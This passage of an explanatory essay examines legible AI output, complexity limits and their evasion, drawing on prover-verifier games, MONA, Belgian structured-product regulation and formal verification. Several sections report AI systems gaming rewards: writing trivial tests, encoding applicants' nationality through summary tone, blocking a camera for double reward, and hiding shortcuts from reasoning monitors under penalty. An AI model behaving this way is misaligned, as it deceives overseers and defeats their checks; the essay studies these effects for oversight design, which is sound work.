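Raters became slower and less accurate at judging solutions from the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI reports that raters made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge with each round. By the end, raters judged them about as well as the starting model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. No people were involved in its training, so a small model may be a usable substitute for human readers, at least in arithmetic.

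Raters also seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on. This comes from a pilot with only ten raters, who saw the rounds in order, so tiredness or practice could have distorted the result. If the result holds, a sneaky prover would be useful for planted-error tests, because it could write mistakes as plausible as a model's own.

The researchers also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the answer was correct. The prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20% during training, and people's judgments of its solutions did not improve significantly in the pilot.

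### The legibility tax

The model trained with the game solved about 60% of the school maths problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this kind of loss a legibility tax, meaning the drop in performance when a model's answers have to be checkable as well as correct.

The 20-point gap may overstate how much performance a model must lose for its output to be easy to check. The model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, so pressure to write clearly also limited how it could reason. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model reason without this constraint and training another to turn the result into a readable justification.

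The figure also may not hold for contracts or code, because the experiment used one set of fairly easy problems with standard solutions, and the researchers knew every correct answer. Current models solve nearly all problems of this kind, so measuring their legibility tax would require much harder ones.

### Translating the answer afterwards

Kim and Lee tried the two-model approach in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). They trained a solver only for correctness and then froze it, so that later training couldn't make it less accurate. They then trained a translator model to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a small verifier could check.

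The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer and argue convincingly for it. In the sneaky role, it sees the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier still learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness so that the verifier must accept the translation whenever the answer is right, but the answer no longer has to be right every time.

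They tested the models on 1,024 school maths problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. These figures measure accuracy, not how easy the translations are to check. Kim and Lee noticed that the translations generally became shorter and better organised, but didn't test them on people.

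The 22.3% is also a weak benchmark. The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2, a small model from 2023, so the figure isn't comparable with the 60% in the OpenAI study. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of the older game didn't let the prover reason before writing its explanation, which could have been another main cause of the low score.

A translator also doesn't correct the solver's mistakes. About 43% of the final answers were wrong, and the translator was meant to present those clearly too. The most important thing left to test is therefore whether people can spot the mistakes in a clear explanation of a wrong answer.

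The method would be harder to use on a lease. In arithmetic, a translation is faithful if it ends with the same number, which a program can confirm. To confirm that a one-page lease means the same as a 48-page one, somebody has to understand both, and a customer who could do that wouldn't need the short version. A regulator could avoid the problem by making the short version binding, so that the leasing company bears any loss from a difference between the two. Code is easier, because the clinic could run the original and rewritten programs on the same inputs and compare the results.

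### Rewarding only steps an overseer can judge

Another approach is to stop a model from learning strategies that people can't follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, favours whatever leads to the highest total reward by the end of a task:

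value of a step = reward now + expected later rewards

This can teach a model a long strategy that nobody understands, as long as it pays off. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

value of a step = reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer judges how useful each step seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. The model can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

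In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the whole problem. A model trained with MONA earned a lower reward in training, mostly because it had fewer opportunities to cheat, but it did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

A loan experiment shows why readable text isn't always easy to check. A model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but for an otherwise identical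 English teacher it stressed how little income was left after expenses.

Both summaries are easy to read and neither mentions nationality, so a reader would have to compare them to notice the problem. With MONA, changing the nationality no longer changed the decision, and the model's score fell to roughly the best possible without that information. The lender lost only the measured accuracy that came from breaking its own rule.

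The third experiment used a simple grid world, where an agent could block a camera and collect its reward twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reanalysed the published results. Agents cheated in 91.5% of runs after ordinary training. After MONA training, they cheated in none and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. But that comparison used a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced it with one that had learned from examples, the agent in the best run still didn't cheat, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

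That drop is probably not a fair measure of how much MONA reduces performance. Heath's best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath attributes the low score to too little training. Farquhar and colleagues also found that an agent with an unreliable overseer could still do well without cheating if allowed to plan a few more steps ahead.

MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers, so each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge. The overseer also has to approve steps without looking at their results. When the researchers based approval on a simulated loan decision, the model went back to hinting at nationality. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because dealing with the risks those systems posed took fewer resources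 with closer monitoring.

### Readable code that also performed better

Google had a choice between readable and unreadable output when it improved the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors sit idle, or the reverse, which wastes whatever is left. AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones, found a rule for choosing machines that fits in seven lines of code. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is then

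score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the machine with the highest score is preferred. If a job would use half of each, the score is −3. If it would use 90% of the processor capacity and 10% of the memory, the score is about −10.1, because much of the memory would be left with little processing power to go with it. An engineer can see from the formula that it favours machines where the job takes a small and balanced share.

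According to the system's white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, the rule keeps an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources from going to waste. Google chose it over deep reinforcement learning, which usually produces a neural network that people can't read, because the short rule performed better and was easier to understand, debug and predict. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

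In this case, readability seems to have had no drawback. But the problem was unusually suitable because other software had already ruled out machines that couldn't run the job, so a bad rule would have wasted capacity without breaking anything. This is also Google's account of its own product, and Beyer (2026), a Google Cloud product manager, now advertises that product as returning human-readable code.

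The same agent has also produced work that is hard to follow. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. Google evidently prefers readable output when it performs well, but doesn't require it.

### Counting the errors that get through

A less accurate model can still be the safer choice if people catch more of its mistakes. The basic relationship is

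undetected errors = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose one coding agent makes an error in 5% of its changes and writes code that is hard to follow, so reviewers catch only 30% of the errors. They miss errors in 5% × 70% = 3.5% of its changes. Another agent makes errors in 10% of its changes but writes clearly, so reviewers catch 80% of them. Although this agent makes twice as many errors, reviewers miss errors in only 10% × 20% = 2% of its changes.

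The clearer agent does better only if reviewers catch more than 65% of its errors. In general, if making output more readable doubles the error rate, the share of errors that reviewers miss must fall by more than half.

This makes the OpenAI result look close to break-even. The model from the game got about 40% of problems wrong, twice as many as the correctness-only model, but raters made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging the correctness-only model. If, for example, they missed 20% of the game model's errors and 40% of the other's, 8% of all answers would be undetected errors for either model. The comparison is rough because the raters' mistakes also included rejecting correct solutions. But it suggests that the older game gained little safety for the accuracy it lost, while a translator that keeps the solver's accuracy would clearly help if people can check its output.

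### Review time and solutions given up

The total cost includes undetected errors, fixing the errors that reviewers catch, and the reviewers' time. The table continues the hypothetical example for 1,000 changes. In this example, an undetected error costs the clinic $2,000, fixing a caught error costs $200, and a reviewer earning $60 an hour needs 30 minutes for each hard-to-read change and 20 minutes for each clear one.

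| | Hard to read | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 50 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 15 | 80 |
| Errors that get through | 35 | 20 |
| Harm from undetected errors | $70,000 | $40,000 |
| Fixing caught errors | $3,000 | $16,000 |
| Review time | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $103,000 | $76,000 |

The clear code saves $27 per change, so it is the better choice unless the hard-to-read code is worth at least $27 more per change in some other way, such as making a search page much faster. If an undetected error cost only $300, the saving would shrink to $1.50 per change, and almost any gain in speed would justify the less readable code. A limit on complexity therefore makes more sense for code that controls patient records than for code that displays the clinic's opening hours on a web page.

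The example leaves out delays while changes wait for review, which can cost more than the reviewer's time. It also leaves out the possibility that a reviewer rejects a good change. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically for a person who questions an AI system's answer one detail at a time. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through but gives the person another chance to reject a true one by mistake.

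Suppose one of the 140 steps in the charity's plan comes too early, and the manager checks randomly chosen steps to see whether everything they rely on has already happened. Checking ten steps would find the misplaced one only 7% of the time, and she would need to check 112 for an 80% chance. If she wrongly faults a sound step 1% of the time, a perfect plan would pass 112 checks only about 32% of the time. Checking just the three irreversible steps would catch the early deletion if she checks correctly, and a perfect plan would pass 97% of the time.

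### Answers with no short readable form

Sometimes the best answer can't be made readable without changing it. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can hardly explain. Farquhar and colleagues point to Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a blunder and realised only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it.

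Some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are also hard to explain. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best comparable method, which had stood for 56 years, needed 49. The new method is a table of coefficients, and *ResearchEVO* (2026), which presents a rival system, says no human can explain why they are optimal. It also calls AlphaEvolve's data-centre rule a black box, but that seems wrong because the rule is a seven-line formula that Google has published.

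People can still check many answers of this kind without understanding them. A program can multiply out the 48 products and confirm the result. A face-recognition system can be tested on people whose identity is known, a Go program can play more games, and software can check formal proofs written in Lean. Requiring a readable explanation in these cases would reduce performance and add little safety.

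The hard cases have neither a readable explanation nor a reliable test. If an AI system proposes a strange ten-year investment strategy for the charity, it may have found something that people have missed, or it may be exploiting a flaw in how its developers measured success. Farquhar and colleagues warn that people can't always tell these apart. By turning the strategy down, the charity could lose a real opportunity, but it would have no good way to know that before committing its money.

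Most leases and office plans aren't like this, since a careful drafter can write them in plain words without losing their meaning. Payroll software falls in between. Each tax rule has a readable form, so limiting the length of each part would sacrifice much less than limiting the length of the whole program.

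## How limits on complexity are evaded

A cap on each part of a payroll program sacrifices less than a cap on the whole, but it is easier to evade. A producer can move the complicated work to a place that nobody measures, leaving the reader no better off. Belgium's financial regulator, the FSMA, has been adjusting its limit on structured products since 2011 as banks changed their designs, so its records are a good guide to how this happens. The records rarely show whether a bank meant to evade the limit. A bank may build a complicated index to get around a rule or to support a more attractive offer, and the customer has the same trouble reading it either way.

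### Moving the complexity elsewhere

The moratorium allows at most three mechanisms in a product's payout formula, so a formula with only a multiplier and a cap passes. But a bank that designs the underlying index can put more calculations there. The index might hold the 30 least volatile shares out of 600, move money into cash when prices swing, and subtract a fixed dividend every year.

The fixed dividend can be expensive. Suppose the index starts at 1,000 points, adds the dividends its companies pay, and subtracts 50 points a year. If the companies pay 3%, the index loses 2% a year compared with one that ignores dividends. If share prices then halve and the companies still pay 3%, 50 points is 10% of the index and the yearly loss grows to 7%. Arthur Cox (2023), an Irish law firm, describes this "downward drag" in its advice on such products.

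In November 2011, within four months, the FSMA closed part of this gap by adding a look-through rule, under which the complexity of whatever the product refers to also counts. The calculations inside a customised index, the FSMA's term for most indices that banks design themselves, may use no more than three mechanisms. Averages, sums, multipliers, caps and measurements of volatility all count as mechanisms. The bank must also fix objective criteria for choosing the shares before it sells the product, so nobody can change them at will later.

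Complex indices spread despite the limit, whose wording seems to allow three mechanisms in the index on top of three in the formula. Banks used customised indices more and more from 2013, and by 2021 these were the most common underlying asset, according to the FSMA's *Annual Report 2022* (2023). Having to assess the indices also gave the regulator more work. In 2020 it examined 28 new indices as well as the products themselves, according to the FSMA's *Annual Report 2020* (2021).

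Banks had other reasons to use these indices. Options on a less volatile index are cheaper, so a bank can offer a larger share of the gains for the same money. The FSMA's *Study on the costs of structured debt instruments* (2023) covered 806 products and found higher average costs for those tied to share indices than for those tied to interest rates. Licence fees may explain part of the difference. However, every interest-rate product also guaranteed the investor's capital, so the study can't isolate the effect of the index.

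The regulator then limited who could buy. Its inspectors had found that banks often didn't ask whether the intended buyers had the specialised knowledge these indices require. In June 2022, the regulator wrote to sellers advising against house indices that optimise the potential payoff (SRPInsights, 2023). Since October 2023, its published guidance has said that sellers should offer complex underlying assets only to "advanced investors". Sellers must also check that a client can judge how the index affects the product, and train their staff to explain it.

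This is an access test based on knowledge instead of wealth. SRPInsights reports that a 2023 product from the insurer Ethias was the first in Belgium tied to a share index since the letter. Rising interest rates also made simpler products easier to sell during that time, so the letter doesn't account for the whole change.

Ireland's central bank dealt with the same problem through warnings to customers. Its *MiFID Structured Retail Product Review* (2022), a letter to the heads of investment firms, noted that low interest rates had moved investors towards more complex products that put their capital at risk. The bank expects a prominent warning about fixed dividends, but it didn't cap the number of calculations in an index.

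### A look-through rule for code

The clinic's coding agent could do what the banks did by submitting one line that calls an outside package of 40,000 lines, instead of submitting 3,000 lines itself. Every complexity count for the pull request would fall, even though the developer would have more code to worry about.

A literal look-through rule would count all 40,000 lines, along with everything that the package itself depends on. Almost any useful change would then fail. The FSMA faced a similar difficulty with well-known share indices, which also involve calculations that customers never see. It treats an index as an established benchmark, outside the count for customised indices, if the index meets several conditions:

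- It has existed for at least a year.
- Its price, method and composition are public.
- Unrelated firms already offer products based on it.
- It has one clear objective and enough different shares.
- Its composition changes no more than once a quarter.

The clinic could adapt most of these by exempting any package that is at least a year old, has public code, does one job and has many unrelated users. A common tool for handling dates would qualify, but a package that the agent's supplier released last week would not. The exemption would save the developer time but would not guarantee safety, because popular packages can still contain serious flaws.

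Producers will try to qualify for any exemption. After the FSMA warned banks about customised indices, more banks applied to have an index recognised as a benchmark. The regulator received 12 applications in 2022 and considered more than half of those indices to be customised. In 2023 it clarified what counts as an unrelated user, so that a bank can't qualify through products issued by its own affiliates.

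### Splitting one thing into several

A function with 12 decisions has a cyclomatic complexity of 13 and fails a limit of 10. A programmer can cut it in half:

```
def can_open(user, record):
    # six checks
    return remaining_checks(user, record)

def remaining_checks(user, record):
    # six more checks
    return True
```

Each function now has six decisions and scores 7, so both pass. The program behaves exactly as before.

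Splitting a function can help a developer if the first part checks the user and the second checks the record, because the developer can study each on its own. If the programmer just cut the list after the sixth check, the developer gains nothing and has to read both parts together, though the complexity score is the same as for the useful split.

A limit on the total would catch the trick, because the two halves add up to 14, one more than the original. But it would also count against the helpful split, and a large program would fail however well its programmers organised it. Grouping works better if it follows the connections between the pieces. A regulator could count two contracts as one when either refers to the other, or when the customer can't end one without the other. That would catch the bakery's three one-page agreements, but not a trap like the one in the finance model, where the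 harm comes from how a seller spreads bad loans over many simple products that don't refer to each other.

People don't always split work when a target rewards it. At the company that told its engineers to double their merged pull requests, the median request got longer. But the company didn't cap the size of requests, and a cap would give engineers, or their coding agents, a more direct reason to split them.

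### Writing for the score

There seems to be no well-documented case of a firm editing a contract only to raise its readability score, but doing so is easy. The bakery's original renewal clause scored 26 on the Flesch scale, and the plain version scored 96. The leasing company could also raise the score by writing, "This lease shall roll on the Set Terms. It shall not do so if we get a Note in the Set Time. Part 4 has both."

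Every word has one syllable, so the clause scores about 113. But it no longer mentions three years, and the owner can't understand it without looking up "Set Terms", "Note" and "Set Time". Counting the items a reader has to look up would expose the problem. New York's insurance law would make this kind of evasion easier, because it leaves defined words out of the score, so an insurer can improve a policy's score by defining its hardest words.

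The EU's key information documents show that text can follow a required format without being clear. They must keep to a page limit and be clear, succinct and comprehensible. But in May 2022, European regulators warned that many of them described products in language both too technical and too generic to convey what the product was or whom it suited, according to Ashurst's *ESAs find structured product and derivative KIDs non-compliant and mandate changes*. The FSMA had already found shortcomings in most of a sample it checked in 2020. The European regulators responded by explaining in more detail what the description should contain.

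This is weaker evidence than a case of deliberate tuning, since firms may simply have written badly. But AI makes tuning easier, because a leasing company could ask for 500 versions of a clause and keep whichever scores highest.

### Changing the label

A producer can also leave the artifact as it is and argue that the limit doesn't apply. In Belgium the simplest way to do this is to use the opt-out for wealthy clients. It covered 48% of the products sold up to the end of 2020. Going by the regulator's running totals, it covered 54% of those added in 2021 and 2022, and 60% in 2023. The number of opt-out products fell from about 290 a year to 114, but the number of other products fell faster, so the rising share may not mean that producers were switching to the opt-out.

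The FSMA applies the threshold to each person separately, so a couple with €300,000 each can't combine their money to qualify.

Whether a limit applies can also depend on a product's legal form. Constant proportion portfolio insurance moves money from risky to safe assets as a portfolio loses value. If a structured product's payout depends on a portfolio run this way, the FSMA counts the mechanisms in the technique. The moratorium doesn't apply to an investment fund that uses the same technique on shares it holds directly, even though the calculation is no easier to follow. The distinction has some logic, because an investor can normally leave such a fund at the current value of its assets, without waiting for a formula to determine a payout.

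The FSMA leaves certain protective features out of the count, so a bank may also describe a feature as good for the customer. In response, the regulator made a closed list of exempt features and stated that multipliers and memory coupons aren't on it. It also restricts the features on the list. For example, a bank can use an average of market readings as the final value, but only over the last third of the product's life. If an index rises steadily from 100 to 140, an average over the whole period is 120, which halves the investor's gain, while an average over the last third is about 133.

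Some designs fit none of the existing categories. In 2014 the FSMA added a rule on subordinated structured products, which rank investors behind other creditors if the issuer fails, because it had not encountered this combination when it wrote the moratorium. It restricted these products to the opt-out, partly because an elaborate return could distract customers from the greater risk of not being repaid. Counting mechanisms would not have led to that decision, so a limit on AI output also needs someone with the authority to deal with unexpected designs.

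Moving abroad does little to help an issuer evade the moratorium, which binds anyone who sells the product in Belgium but doesn't cover sales in other countries. A rule for AI-written leases could likewise bind the leasing company, which has customers in the country, instead of the developer of its AI system, which may have none there.

### Summaries that don't match

A short, clear summary can satisfy a limit while a different document determines what the customer pays. The FSMA found such a case when it compared one foreign issuer's Belgian advertisements with its information document. On 12 occasions between October 2016 and September 2019, across five products, the issuer charged investors more for selling early than the advertisements stated. It repaid the excess after the FSMA intervened.

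Some firms also left sales charges out of the standard cost figure in their information documents, so the FSMA had to recalculate the figure before it could compare the 806 products in its study.

EU law forbids advertisements that are inconsistent with the prospectus, the full legal document. That ban doesn't by itself settle which version binds the customer, although in the Belgian case the repayment gave customers the advertised terms. A rule for AI-written contracts could give the customer whichever terms are better for her when the summary and the contract differ.

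That would still leave omissions, because a one-page summary of the bakery's lease that never mentions renewal doesn't contradict page 31. The FSMA handles a similar problem by requiring sellers to state all costs in their marketing material, not only in the prospectus. A regulator could go further and make renewals, fees and penalties unenforceable unless they appear in the summary.

For code, no rule can make the summary prevail, because the computer runs only the program. The clinic's agent described its pull request as a faster search page. The clinic could have its review tool block any change to the access rules that the description doesn't mention, but once such a change is live, the description has no effect on who gets access.

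### Evasion that nobody intends

Training can teach an AI system to get around a limit even if no person wants it to. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns rewards for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. In the simplest case, training favours the violation if

extra reward > chance of detection × penalty

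Suppose an agent gains 10 points from a violation but loses 50 if it is caught, and the monitor catches 15% of violations. The expected penalty is 7.5 points, so the agent scores higher on average by breaking the rule. If a better monitor catches 25%, the expected penalty is 12.5 points and the agent does better by obeying, at least until it finds a violation that the monitor catches less often. Baum argues that more training can therefore make an agent less safe, and that a better monitor helps but doesn't solve the problem. This is an analysis of incentives, so it can't establish how often real training has this effect.

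Google observed something similar by accident. In a small training run that was not used for any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working towards an answer. A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without really doing the task, such as by writing code that passes only the supplied tests.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without a penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused it to mention them less.

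If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model only by the words it used would have seen a large improvement, even though it was taking more shortcuts.

This effect can appear without a penalty aimed at shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a model that was penalised only for moving away from its original behaviour. It learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

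These results concern a model's reasoning rather than its finished work. A model can leave a shortcut out of its notes, but a reviewer can still find the shortcut if it is in the code. So Google's result doesn't imply that penalizing complex code would make the code itself deceptive. The penalty might work as intended, as similar pressure partly did in OpenAI's game, where training a model to convince a small verifier also made its solutions easier for people to judge.

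The danger of training against a sign of a problem does carry over. An agent penalised for a high complexity score can lower the score by writing simpler code, but also by splitting functions, calling a large package or leaving out a check, and training will favour whichever is easiest. The loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, in which a model learned to hint at applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries, is closer to the case of a finished artifact than Google's run is.

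Newer models may evade complexity limits less often. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That should help with rules whose purpose is obvious. It may help less with a numerical cap, because an agent that splits a function to get under the cap has fully complied with it.

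### Which countermeasures would work

The table compares three countermeasures, on the assumption that a planted-error test gives readers every connected document and that liability means paying for the harm an artifact causes.

| Evasion | Look-through rule | Planted-error test | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving complexity elsewhere | Yes, as far as it counts | Yes, if some errors are in the linked material | If someone traces the harm |
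| Splitting | Only if it groups linked pieces | Yes | If someone traces the harm |
| Writing for the score | Partly, by counting definitions | Yes | Weakly |
| Changing the label | No | No, if the test is also optional for that label | Yes, if it covers every label |
| Mismatched summary | No | Yes, if questions concern the binding text | Yes, especially if the summary binds |
| Unintended evasion in training | Partly | Yes, if the tests stay out of training | Gives the developer a reason to look |

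The planted-error test catches the widest range of evasions because the tester doesn't need to know the trick in advance. If owners can't find the planted renewal, the lease fails, whether the cause is a linked policy, a strange definition or a misleading summary. But a tester can only check a sample, and a leasing company that trains its AI system on the results will eventually get leases written to pass the test, so the tester would have to keep the planted terms secret and change them regularly.

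A look-through rule takes less effort to apply to every artifact, so it is a sensible first check for contracts and code with many references. Liability works best against relabelling, because a customer loses the same money whether the company calls the agreement a lease or a subscription. Liability protects the clinic's patients least, because they may never learn that someone opened their records.

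## Machine-checked guarantees in place of human reading

The factoring puzzle described earlier is hard to solve but easy to check, because anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 7,019 times 5,683 is 39,888,977. The two factors are a certificate, meaning extra material that lets a simple, trusted program confirm a stated property. A rule for AI output could similarly allow a contract, program or plan to be as complicated as the job required, as long as it came with a certificate, so that nobody would have to read the whole thing.

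### A fixed structure for financial products

Buyers can't detect the financial trap described earlier because they would have to find an unusually dense part of a large graph. Zuckerman (2019), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, solves this problem by requiring the seller to use a published graph constructed so that it provably has no such part. The seller can still put the bad assets anywhere in the graph, but the buyer only has to check that the seller's products match it, which a short program can do.

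The graph is an expander, which means any small group of assets connects to many different products. Zuckerman needs a strong version of this property. Suppose each asset appears in *d* products. For any group of *ℓ* assets, at least (*d* − Δ)*ℓ* products must contain exactly one of them, where Δ is much smaller than *d*.

In an invented example, a seller has 1,000 assets, ten of which are lemons, and 100,000 products with ten assets each. Each asset appears in 1,000 products, so the lemons fill 10,000 places. A seller who could choose any graph might put all ten lemons into the same 1,000 products. If the required graph has a Δ of 200, then wherever the seller puts the lemons, at least 8,000 products contain exactly one. That leaves at most 2,000 places in products with more than one lemon, so at most 200 products can contain all ten.

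This limits what the seller can gain. If a good asset is worth *δ* more than a lemon on average, replacing *ℓ* good assets with lemons lowers the total value of the products by *dℓδ*. Zuckerman proves that rearranging the lemons can change the value of any one slice of the payouts by at most Δ*ℓδ*, which is a fifth as much in this example. The change is small because any two arrangements have nearly the same number of products with no lemons and nearly the same number with exactly one, so most of the differences cancel out. Buyers still lose money on the lemons themselves, but the seller's choice of where to put them adds little to that loss.

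Sorting the assets at random sounds simpler, but the buyer would have to trust that the order was random. A seller who used the time of day to generate the order, for example, could try many times of day and keep the most profitable order.

The construction isn't ready to use as a rule. It works only if the lemons fill fewer places than there are products, which excludes the earlier example of 5,000 bad loans in 1,000 pools. With the sizes in the earlier table of lemon costs (10,000 classes, 2,500 products and 400 loans per product), Zuckerman's main formula guarantees nothing even if only one class is a lemon. The analysis also leaves out products built from other products, where the trap did the most damage. Better graphs might help with the first two problems.

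The principle could still be useful for simpler artifacts. A regulator could require every small-business lease to state its exit conditions in a standard form, and forbid any that depend on another agreement. A program could check both requirements without judging the rest of the lease. The three one-page agreements that together trapped the bakery would fail this check, no matter how plainly the leasing company worded them.

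### Specification, proof and checker

Formal verification applies the same idea to software. One person writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. Someone else, possibly an AI system, writes a proof that the code meets it. A fairly small program called a checker then tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. It doesn't matter if the proof is enormous or its author is careless or dishonest, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

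A specification for the clinic's access check might be:

```
For every user and every record:
    can_open(user, record) returns True
    exactly when
    user.site = record.site, and the record is not locked
```

The proof is easy here. The original function returns True in only one place, and the program reaches it only if the sites match and the record is unlocked. If the coding agent removes the site check, no proof is possible, because a receptionist at one site could open a record at another. A specification would have caught the change that the complexity measures and the clinic's tests missed.

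The specification needs the words "exactly when". If it said only that nobody may open a record from another site, a function that always refused access would meet it, and the clinic would have a program that was proven to meet its specification but was unusable.

A person therefore still has to read the specification and the definitions behind it. For example, they have to check whether "user.site" means the place where a receptionist normally works or the place where she logged in today. The clinic's developer also has to confirm that every screen uses this function. If the new search page reads the database directly, it exposes the records even though the proof about the function is still valid.

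### AI-written proofs in mathematics

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI systems can write such proofs on a large scale. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a proof of that theorem in Lean, the proof-checking language, in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof ran to 129 pages, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has more than 175,000 modules, which passed formal checks that included two independent verifiers. Programs checked both proofs, so nobody had to read either in full.

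Machine-checked work can also be short. In December, Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, in a five-page paper. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper also passed a machine check. An operator is a rule for moving the points of a space, and the question was whether every operator of a certain kind must keep the points of some smaller subspace inside that subspace. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

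Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) illustrates what people still need to do. The auditors rebuilt the 3,753 lines of Lean from source, ran the proof through three separate checkers, and confirmed that it relied on only three standard axioms. They also tested one of the checkers with a planted error. They left out an axiom that the proof needs, and the checker rejected the proof, as it should.

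The auditors then compared the formal statement with the question mathematicians had asked. That question is about closed subspaces (those that contain all their limit points) of a Hilbert space (a space with well-defined lengths and angles). The auditors also proved in Lean that Claude's theorem would be false without the word "closed". If the statement had allowed any Banach space, a more general kind, a valid proof might only have repeated a result from the 1980s. The checker can't catch such mistakes because it checks the proof only against the formal statement.

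The work this would take for ordinary software is harder to estimate. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 100,000 lines for every page of Wiles's paper, while the invariant subspace proof has about 750 lines per page. The difference presumably depends on how much earlier mathematics Claude also had to formalise. There seem to be no public figures for an AI system that both writes and verifies a typical business program. Mathematics is also a favourable case, since mathematicians had already agreed on precise definitions, while the clinic would have to write its own.

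Suppose a specialist needs three days at $100 an hour to specify the clinic's access rules, and the coding agent then spends $5 on a new proof after each change. Verification would cost $7,400 over 1,000 changes. If an undetected error costs $2,000, as in the earlier example, verification pays for itself by preventing four errors. That seems plausible for patient records, but not for the page with the clinic's opening hours.

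### Contract terms supplied as a program

A contract can also come with a program that calculates what each party owes. In 2010, the SEC proposed this for asset-backed securities, which pay investors from a pool of loans. The payment rules, known as the waterfall, determine who gets paid first and what changes when borrowers default. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2010), most issuers would have had to file these rules as Python source code. An investor could have downloaded the code, entered assumptions about interest rates and defaults, and seen the resulting payments.

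Investors at the time received only a prose description. They had to turn it into code themselves, could make mistakes doing so, and often couldn't finish before deciding whether to buy. According to American Banker's *Bridging Waterfall Gap Between Issuers and Investors Faces Big Hurdles*, Joseph Masri, who chaired a securitization roundtable at the industry group RMA, wrote that investors would spend less time converting text and more time understanding the deals. In *Taking the Plunge* (2010), the law firm Kirkland & Ellis objected to the difficulty, cost and potential liability.

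Issuers would also have had to supply sample inputs and their expected results so investors could confirm that the program ran correctly. The SEC didn't plan to test the code before filing. A few matching samples can't prove that a program agrees with the contract, so the proposal required both the program and the prose to be accurate, and an issuer couldn't excuse an error in one by pointing to the other.

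The SEC dropped the requirement from a revised package in 2011 but said it would propose it again. In its final rules, the SEC (2014) did not adopt the program "at this time" but listed it among the proposals that "remain outstanding". SIFMA's *Regulation AB II Proposed Provisions Not Finalized* (2014), a letter from a trade group for securities firms, called the proposal unclear and asked for a new version before the SEC went any further. The proposal seems to have stalled there.

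Opponents argued that the market had already solved the problem. *Meeting with Representatives of Intex Solutions, Inc* (Cheng, 2015) records a meeting between SEC staff and Intex, which sells software for modelling these securities. Intex brought a report by the law professor Ryan Bubb, whom it had paid. Bubb argued that issuers already disclosed the payment rules and that investors could license models from Intex, Bloomberg and others. Intex had an interest in this conclusion, but the argument has some force for professional investors who can afford the software.

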